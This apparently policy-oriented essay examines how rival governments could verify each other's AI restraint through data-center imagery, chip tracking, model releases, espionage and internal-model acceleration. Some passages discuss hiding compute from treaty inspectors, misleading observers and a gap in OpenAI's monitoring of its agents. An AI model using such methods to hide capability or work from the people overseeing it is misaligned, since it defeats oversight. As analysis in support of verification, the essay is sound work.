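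Chinese sites are harder to study this way because their substations are often inside buildings and many of the companies involved publish little. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data center capacity, for all kinds of computing, differ by a factor of 15. SemiAnalysis's own count, which covers more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 gigawatts. Beijing can probably learn more about American data centers from public records alone than Washington can about Chinese ones.

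### From a photograph to a number of chips

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that it had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye first had to decide which buildings held AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the north zone have few or no cooling towers. AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary servers, so they need far more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore excluded the north zone, which left four finished buildings.

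They then estimated power from cooling. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much computing a building can hold. Epoch AI's model estimates how much heat one cooling unit can remove from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. The remaining step is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

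where IT power is the electricity available to the computers and the overhead accounts for heat from other equipment. For the four buildings this came to 286 megawatts.

Not all of that capacity was in use. In some images, colored smears on the fans showed that they were turning, and one image showed water vapor over a cooling tower. Three of the buildings appeared to be running. According to local reports, about 76 percent of the server racks in the surrounding development area were in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page adjusts for both figures and gives 170 megawatts in use.

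The last step, from power to chips, is

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overheads)

where the overheads cover the rest of the server and the network. No satellite can see which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the type from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They arrived at 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B, or about 1.5 kilowatts for each chip. Together these equal 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

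Errors can enter at each of these steps. According to manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity of a cooling unit could be half or double the model's estimate. Epoch AI reports that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. But it measured those errors on the same sites it used to adjust the model, so the model may be less accurate for an unfamiliar design. At Fairwater, Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which is impossible for a building of that size. At Horinger, the 76 percent occupancy rate describes the whole development area and may be wrong for Huawei's buildings.

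The type of chip is uncertain too. Huawei probably fills its own buildings with its own chips, but other sites may use different ones. China Economic Review's *Secret supply chains* (2026) mentions an allegation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips at another facility in Inner Mongolia. If the allegation is true, an observer who assumed Huawei chips there would underestimate the site's computing power, because Nvidia's chips do more computing per watt. Cottier and Bye checked their result by noting that Horinger would have used only about 11 percent of all the 910C chips sold, but that check relies on the same disputed sales figures they used to infer the type of chip.

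Even with these errors, the estimate shows that Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the interval for Horinger is 3 to 12 percent of that. But the estimate is too imprecise to confirm a promise to run Horinger at 20 percent below its capacity. Growth is easier to detect than size, because most errors in the cooling model affect estimates from two pictures of the same building equally. A new row of cooling towers is therefore good evidence of expansion, even if the row's exact capacity is unknown.

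Observers can also spot a data center well before it starts running. Builders cleared the land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, which gave 20 months' warning. It is harder to tell exactly when a building starts up. One was not fully working in an image from March 5, 2026, but was working in the next, from May 12. Epoch AI had only seven high-resolution images of the site, the latest from August, and published its estimate in November. A government could look far more often, and would need to in order to follow the leaders. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of about a third every three months.

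| Input | What outsiders observe | Usual delay | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Revenue, prices, analysts' reports | About three months | About 1.5 times either way; estimates for Huawei differ fourfold |
| Shipments | Customs records, court cases, dealers' listings | Most of a year or longer | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled to China |
| Construction | Satellite images, news reports | Days to months | Small, once the site is known |
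| Power supply | Permits, generators, substations | Sometimes known before opening | 139 to 190 megawatts per building at Abilene |
| Cooling | High-resolution images | Days to months | Within 1.4 times in 80 percent of cases |
| Chips in a building | Nothing directly | Same as cooling | 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger |

### Finding sites that nobody has declared

Horinger was easy to find because officials held a ceremony when work began. Opinions differ on whether a rival could find a site whose owner wanted to keep it secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that large sites are hard to hide because they need massive cooling equipment to keep their chips from overheating.

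Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute as of December 3, 2026, with an interval from 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest recent sites. Many data centers under 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of compute, have received less attention. One exception to the rule about cooling is Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

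Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that a treaty's inspectors should track chips and not count on finding secret data centers. Their main reason is that developers may learn to spread one training run over many distant sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could then use 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Each would need about 6 megawatts, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of ordinary data centers already have more power than that. They think a state could hide data centers of this size if it had the chips.

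They give two other reasons. First, most data centers contain no AI chips, so searching all of them would waste effort and might needlessly expose sensitive government networks. Second, because fewer than 20 plants make the chips, inspectors could track each new chip from the start. Inspectors would still watch construction as a second line of defense.

The strength of this argument depends on how much it costs to spread out a training run. In 2024 the best evidence was Gemini, which Google had trained across several data centers joined by its own fast network. Researchers had also trained small models over much slower connections. Scher and Thiergart mention an extra cost of 30 percent, but only to illustrate what a government could afford. If the actual extra cost for a frontier model is much higher, developers will still need big sites, so satellites will remain useful.

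Epoch AI mostly studies companies that announce their projects to investors and customers, while Scher and Thiergart imagine a rich state that is breaking a treaty. The early steps of reciprocal restraint would mostly involve large, known projects, which satellites can monitor well enough. Secret sites become a bigger worry once restraint requires the parties to give something up. Tracking chips would help detect those sites, but it needs cooperation from chipmakers and chip owners, which nobody has promised in the early steps.

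Putting AI data centers in military facilities would make the problem worse. Another country can photograph a base from orbit, but new power lines and cooling units there could serve many purposes, and the host has good reasons to keep inspectors out. Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments keep AI data centers out of sensitive military sites.

Even a treaty with full cooperation would miss some chips. The agreement proposed in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would require countries to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. In a November 2025 post, a MIRI researcher expected such a regime to find effectively all newly made chips and the vast majority of existing ones. The researcher wrote that "nobody knows" how many would escape, but guessed between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents.

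That range runs from an eighth of Horinger to about six Horingers. The researcher did not derive it from data, but even its upper end is below Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers, who faced only export controls, have already brought into China. The researcher expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them. But better algorithms would let the owner do more with each remaining chip.

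### Rented chips

A country's data centers are also a poor guide to the compute its companies use. Megaspeed, for example, put Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication ServerNews, cites the South China Morning Post for a forecast that Chinese companies will use the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in foreign clouds in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's compute. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

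If China promised to stop building data centers at home, its companies could make up for it by renting more computing capacity abroad. Satellites would show a new data center in Malaysia but not who its customers were. A rival would need the cloud companies' records to identify them.

American developers also rent much of their compute. Epoch AI notes that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it, or how much of it they use, because the contracts are often secret. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, an older data center near Colossus 2, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. Counting every chip as the building owner's would therefore overstate the compute SpaceXAI uses and understate Anthropic's.

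### What the chips are doing

A rival that knew about every building, chip and tenant still would not know what the chips were doing. Fans and water vapor show only that the computers are running. The data centers in Epoch AI's database may run experiments, train models or serve customers, and the same site can switch between these without any change that a satellite could see.

Changes in a site's power use might offer a clue to the work done there, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify that work this way if a capable state were trying to mislead the observer. Developers' publications often don't help either, even after a model is released. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, which covers the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform, notes that DeepSeek is widely reported to train on Huawei chips but has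 not confirmed this in its technical documents.

Huawei's servers at Horinger suit both training and inference, and the campus probably has many users. In August 2026, the photographs would have looked the same whether its three running buildings were being used to answer chatbot questions, train a new model or test hundreds of research ideas.

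## What can a rival learn about algorithms and the people who invent them?

When one of those research ideas works, the result may be only a few lines of code, so nothing changes outside the building. The experiments behind it can be small too. MIRI cites an early study that found researchers had developed and tested about two-thirds of recent AI innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about 19 kilowatts, roughly as much as 18 American homes. Developers often need far more chips to confirm that a method works at full scale, but they can use chips that would have been running anyway.

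A rival therefore has to learn about algorithms indirectly, from publications, released models, people who change jobs, and spies. All of these are better at revealing that a developer has advanced than at confirming that it has held back.

### Papers and open weights

A good research paper gives the equations, the experiments and sometimes the code. But the company that did the research decides when to publish, so the paper can appear a month later, several years later or never. Readers also cannot tell whether the company still uses the method or has replaced it with a better one.

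A partial account of an algorithm is sometimes enough for a rival to nearly reproduce it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite having limited public information.

Some developers also publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model, study its design and test it without the developer's help. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way, using rented cloud chips. The model was about two months behind the best American models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own tests, some of which are not public (CAISI,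 2026).

Open weights let a government check a rival's claims about a finished model. They do not include the training data, the training program or the failed experiments, and they do not show what the developer has worked on since.

### What a released model gives away

Many American companies keep their weights secret and let customers use their models only over the internet. A rival with an account can still measure what a model can do, how fast it answers and what it costs. Speed is a clue to a model's size. Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they may be several times smaller than the models OpenAI derived them from.

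Price is harder to interpret. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than a comparable American model, depending on the test. A low price can come from a better algorithm, but also from a smaller model, cheaper electricity or a company's willingness to lose money.

Rivals also learn from a release that something can be done. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering). OpenAI published little about how it had trained the model, yet several other developers had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek trained its own, R1, with perhaps a tenth of the compute used for o1, although the figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

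This evidence arrives late because companies finish models well before they release them. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). The paper assumes that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026. If so, 114 days passed before the public could use Fable 5, a closely related model.

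Once a model is available, a rival can train its own model on the answers, which is usually called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) from Claude, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1. The copies can be good. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 73 percent on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 80, though a copy with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.

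Distillation might take a few months, the time needed to collect another model's answers and train on them. It gives the copier a skill without the method that produced it, and it stops working if the other company keeps its best model in-house. The company whose model is copied may also learn something, because the questions pass through its servers. Anthropic says it has traced such copying to Chinese laboratories, so it can tell where some of their progress came from. In September 2026 China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Claude, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

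### How long does a secret last?

The best available measure is how long followers take to match a leader's released model. Researchers compare American models with Chinese ones, or closed models with open-weight ones. The two comparisons overlap heavily because most leading open-weight models are Chinese.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such measurements, most of which use an index that combines many tests into one score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) applied the same index to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026. CAISI ran its own set of tests, as did Cloutier and colleagues.

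| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January | 4 on average |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, work as agents | 4.8 to 6 |
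| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking skills | 6 to 7 |

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months, so the six-month gap in Gan's model of a pause is reasonable. The gap may be shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model but about five or six months to match the first good agents, though two or three episodes are weak evidence of a trend.

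The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Kimi K3 looked less than two months behind on one popular index. But when British and American government testers gave it 41 hacking tasks, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

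All the figures in the table measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. A rival that wants to know how long a new secret will last has to estimate how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese company, would need almost nine months from April to match Mythos.

None of these numbers measures algorithms alone. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company that is six months behind with a tenth of the compute might have better algorithms than the leader, or it might owe its position to distillation. It might also have matched the leader's results by a different method, in which case the leader's method would still be secret.

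Measuring a rival's lag from a model's release also understates how long the secret lasted. OpenAI finished GPT-4 seven months before rivals could use it and learn from it. If a rival then needed five months to catch up, the secret lasted a year, or longer counting from when the researchers found the method.

The worst problem for reciprocal restraint is that the gap can narrow for opposite reasons. Chinese companies may have sped up, or American companies may have slowed down or kept improving their best models without releasing them. In July, scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their strongest models and that this explained much of Kimi K3's apparent success. Someone in Beijing looking for signs of American restraint would have seen the same narrowing in each case.

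### Following the researchers

Methods also spread when people change jobs. A company that hires a competitor's researcher can learn of a secret within weeks, but only about projects the researcher had seen, and the information soon goes out of date. Researchers also gossip. scaling01 estimates the size of several American models partly from a remark by the head of Cursor, a company that makes coding software.

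Much less of this movement is from the United States to China. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch AI guesses that pay is part of the reason, since junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for price differences between the countries.

Since the beginning of 2026, China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg reported in September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission to travel abroad too, even for short trips. Officials had grown more worried about losing people and technology after Meta bought the Chinese company Manus for $2 billion, a purchase that Beijing forced it to undo. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving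 over national security* (2026) reported that new border rules the same month let the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they broke the law in ways that threatened national or industrial security. Foreigners will probably hear less from Chinese researchers at conferences as a result.

Even so, people are easier to observe than algorithms. They put their names on papers, give talks and update their online profiles, and companies advertise the jobs they want to fill. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and says the group critical to frontier development is commonly thought to number in the hundreds. One MIRI researcher's uncertain gut estimate is that algorithms would improve at about a third of their present rate if the best 500 people stopped working on frontier AI.

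A rival's intelligence agency could follow 500 top researchers. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a government might find it hard to recruit such people secretly. Suppose a program needs 50 of the 500, and the rival has a 10 percent chance of noticing each disappearance. If the chances are independent, the rival has a more than 99 percent chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.9^50). It would still have to tell the recruits apart from people who had dropped out of sight for innocent reasons. If 10 of the 500 (2 percent) do so in a normal year, another 50 would stand out clearly.

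However, this argument works only for a new project that has to take people away from their old jobs. A company that secretly breaks a promise in its own laboratory recruits nobody, so its researchers' profiles still list the same employer.

The argument also assumes that research needs many people. If AI systems did most of the work and the secret program needed only five experts, the chance of noticing at least one would fall to 41 percent, and five extra disappearances would be hard to distinguish from the usual 10. Barnett and the MIRI researcher concede that automation would weaken this kind of check. The researcher wrote in November 2025 that, as far as they knew, AI systems were not yet driving progress. Eight months later, employees of the leading companies were asking for tools to pace automated AI research. As that research grows, hidden work will become more productive and lists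 of names will become less useful for detecting it.

### Spies

A rival can use espionage to obtain what a company keeps private, such as current experiments and unreleased weights. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that AI companies are easy targets because employees change jobs often and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign government could bribe or threaten insiders, break into the network or plant spyware in the hardware. Weights are also easy to carry, since those of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

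The article concludes that a country racing ahead would soon leak its secrets, and its rival's algorithms would become as good as its own. If this is right, cheating is less tempting, because the cheater cannot keep its advantage. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, apply similar reasoning to restraint. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal, so China would slow down as well.

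Neither article measures how much theft happens, and the amount is unknown. The gap between American and Chinese models does not reveal it, because a tenfold shortage of compute could keep Chinese companies behind even if they had stolen every algorithm. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) notes that the two countries have accused each other of stealing model capabilities, but accusations are poor evidence of how much was taken.

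The delay before espionage reveals a breakthrough is unpredictable. A well-placed insider might report one the same day, or a government might have nobody in the right company for years. Stolen documents can prove that a project exists, but an agent who finds no sign of one may have looked in the wrong place. A government with proof may keep quiet to protect its source, and then it cannot easily explain to the other side, or to its own companies, why it has stopped cooperating. Companies that want to restrain each other directly cannot lawfully use espionage.

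### Which side is more exposed?

Americans can lawfully learn more about Chinese algorithms than the Chinese can about American ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still publish the weights of leading models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs closed. Meta, once the main American champion of open models, has moved toward closed ones, although it plans to release open versions eventually. Chinese observers can test the closed American models they have access to, but they cannot inspect the models' internals.

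Spying and staff movements may favor China. American companies are ahead and so have more worth stealing, and their Chinese employees are especially vulnerable to pressure from Beijing, according to AI Frontiers. China's travel limits make its researchers harder for foreigners to approach. American data centers are also easier to study than Chinese ones. Osgood's scheme would let the two countries make use of these differences, with American companies publishing more about their methods and China disclosing more about its data centers.

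China's openness depends on government policy, and in 2026 that policy became less certain. In July Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". But he also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these goals. Reuters reported the same month that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Some companies were already becoming less open. Alibaba, for example, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as an online service.

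On October 16 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Foreigners would still see most of what they see now. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft does not cover access through websites and apps, or technology already public through papers and open-source releases, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Within a week an account tied to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open-source release and overseas licensing (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026).

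According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the outright bans would cover the core technologies of large models trained on key national data, and of agents that serve national defense, vital information networks or core government functions. These systems are more sensitive, and they are the ones a rival government would most like to see. Beijing also learns from registration what its companies plan to send abroad, and it can refuse by denying a license. Public comment on the draft closed on November 15.

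### When the journals go quiet

If Chinese developers did stop publishing, rivals would learn something from the silence. In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and they announced it in the leading American physics journal. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how other physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission and that the best-known physicists in the field no longer appeared in them. He inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

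Flyorov was right, and he could work it out because physicists had recently published so much about fission, including about a hundred papers in 1939. But the missing papers were a late and crude signal. American physicists began withholding papers in 1940, more than a year before their government committed to a full bomb program, so the journals looked much the same whether a few laboratories were doing preliminary work or thousands of people were building a weapon. Soviet spies in Britain had also reported on the British bomb study in 1941, months before Flyorov's letter, and historians disagree about how much the letter mattered.

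An observer would learn most if a company that now publishes a lot, such as DeepSeek, suddenly stopped publishing. Silence from OpenAI or Anthropic would reveal less, because they already keep much of their work secret for commercial reasons.

Silence is much weaker evidence of restraint, because a company stops publishing on a line of research whether it has ended the work or made it secret. A rival would learn more from seeing the same researchers publish steadily on another subject, such as medicine or AI safety. If Flyorov had found the missing physicists publishing regularly on cosmic rays, he would have had less reason to suspect a bomb. This is reassuring only while research takes up the researchers' own time, because a scientist whose AI agents are improving the next model can spend the day writing about medicine.

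## What can a rival learn about models used only inside the company?

The AI agents that improve the next model may run on a model that nobody outside the company has used. A rival then cannot test the system doing the research, and the company's lead can grow for months while its public products stay the same.

### How an unreleased model speeds up its successor

The process starts when a company finishes training a model and gives its own staff access. The model writes code for experiments, helps run them and looks for cheaper ways to train. Researchers get more done, so the company finds improvements sooner and builds them into the next model. The staff then switch to that model and repeat the cycle, which requires no new buildings or extra chips.

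Anthropic tests each new model by having it try to make training code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed. In April 2026, Mythos Preview, then unreleased, reached about 52 times the original speed, Tom's Hardware reported.

According to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), the cycle keeps accelerating only if three links hold: a more capable model supplies more research labor, the extra labor increases the total research effort, and the extra effort produces a better model. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure about the second, because experiments also need chips, and a shortage could still slow research later.

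A rival should worry because the delay before a model's release can hide a speed-up. Suppose two companies are level, and each releases its models four months after finishing them. One then doubles its pace with the help of its newest model. Four months later, it has made eight months of progress at the old pace and its competitor has made four, but the best model that outsiders can test was finished before the speed-up.

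### How far ahead are the internal models?

Outsiders sometimes learn what an internal model can do because the company announces a result. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that an internal model had found the disproof and that nine outside mathematicians had verified it. According to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in six papers dated December 4.

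Rivals could learn from both results that OpenAI had a model with remarkable mathematical ability, but not how long OpenAI had had it or whether its staff were also using it for AI research. OpenAI chose when to publish, and a company that wanted to seem less advanced could have kept the proofs to itself.

Anthropic's Mythos is easier to date. A chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows when most Anthropic employees could first use each internal version. Brinton writes in *If it's not safe for the public* that the chart begins in late February 2026 with an early version of Mythos Preview. Cloutier and colleagues date the public release of the related Fable 5 to early June, so Anthropic's employees had a head start of about three and a half months.

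The gap did not close after that. Brinton compared Anthropic's best internal model with its best public one for each day from late February to late September. The internal model was ahead by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined index from Epoch AI. The average is 5.4 points if we account for a period when the public lost access to Fable.

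Some of these delays were meant to make AI safer. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives three examples: Anthropic voluntarily held back Mythos, and the US government delayed Fable with export controls and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The essay warns that such delays may do harm by widening the gap between internal and public models.

A delayed release can mislead rivals who are trying to match each other's restraint. The delay is easy to see and looks like a concession, but the company can keep using the model for research in the meantime. A rival that responded by halting a data center would give up computing power in exchange for a delay that might cost the other company only revenue.

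### How much faster is the research?

Tests of public models have given outsiders a misleading picture of the pace of AI progress. In August 2026, IFP noted that Anthropic's own tests suggested faster progress since Mythos, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains how the data could support both views. The results for Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it, but they no longer fit that pattern when its internal models are included.

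The internal data come from an unusually close study. A small METR team worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, with total hours equal to those of two or three full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

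Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that this conclusion is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's scores on the capabilities index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than those of other companies.

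METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Rivals cannot check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Even with full access, METR found several plausible interpretations for much of this evidence.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, used METR's figures to estimate how much of the speed-up AI had caused. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4 percent. The group now expects AI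 that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Its individual methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

These forecasters follow the companies closely, yet they didn't notice the change until METR published. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. A rival government could have listened to these insiders, but it would have had to decide whether they were describing what they saw or promoting their employers.

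In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling the pace of overall progress takes a much larger increase in research labor. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Progress comes from more compute and better software. If each used to supply half of it, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to advance three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She then assumes that labor and compute for experiments matter equally in finding software improvements, so software speeds up only with the square root of labor. Making it two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labor. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she estimates that the present increase in labor is perhaps tenfold.

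Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models, close to Cotra's estimate. Such reports are hard to interpret. Anthropic earlier described a gain of 4 times from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers this very unlikely to be true if it means that AI helped as much as giving every employee four hours for each hour worked. Anthropic's engineers also wrote eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but the company's own *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

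Outsiders can also test public models on the kinds of work that AI research involves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached up to 27 hours, and METR found that this length doubled about every 3.6 months. The models did worse at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

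In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported on a test closer to original research, in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol got 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 got 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

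Epoch AI's result is compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because a model that cannot invent a good method may still save months of engineering for a researcher who can. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing tests concentrate on software engineering, and that it is unclear how far good scores translate into productivity at work. METR's study comes closest to measuring the speed-up directly, but it covers only Anthropic, which controlled what the public could read. Using all this evidence, someone in Beijing could defend almost any figure for the speed-up from just above 1 to about 3.

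The evidence also arrives late. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days after July 15.

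Companies do not always have a complete view of their own models either. In October 2026 METR published a review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. When the testing began, the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs with its most capable models. An inspector who relied on the company's earlier monitoring records would not have seen what models did during those runs.

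### What the law makes companies disclose

Several laws now cover companies' internal use of AI models, but they were written to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and rivals learn little from them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

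Anyone, including a foreign government, can read the published frameworks. The summaries are confidential because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, so neither domestic competitors nor foreign governments have a right to see them. Even the officials who receive the summaries may not learn when a company's staff began using a new model or how much it speeds up their research, which are the things a rival would most like to know, because the law does not require the company to state either. A company must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others.

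New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's law closely. The revised act creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, and it generally leaves out models used purely for a company's own internal processes. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also assess risks during development. They report the results to the European Commission's AI Office, normally before release, and the office must protect their confidential information. European officials may therefore receive no report on a model that stays inside an American laboratory for six months until the end of that time.

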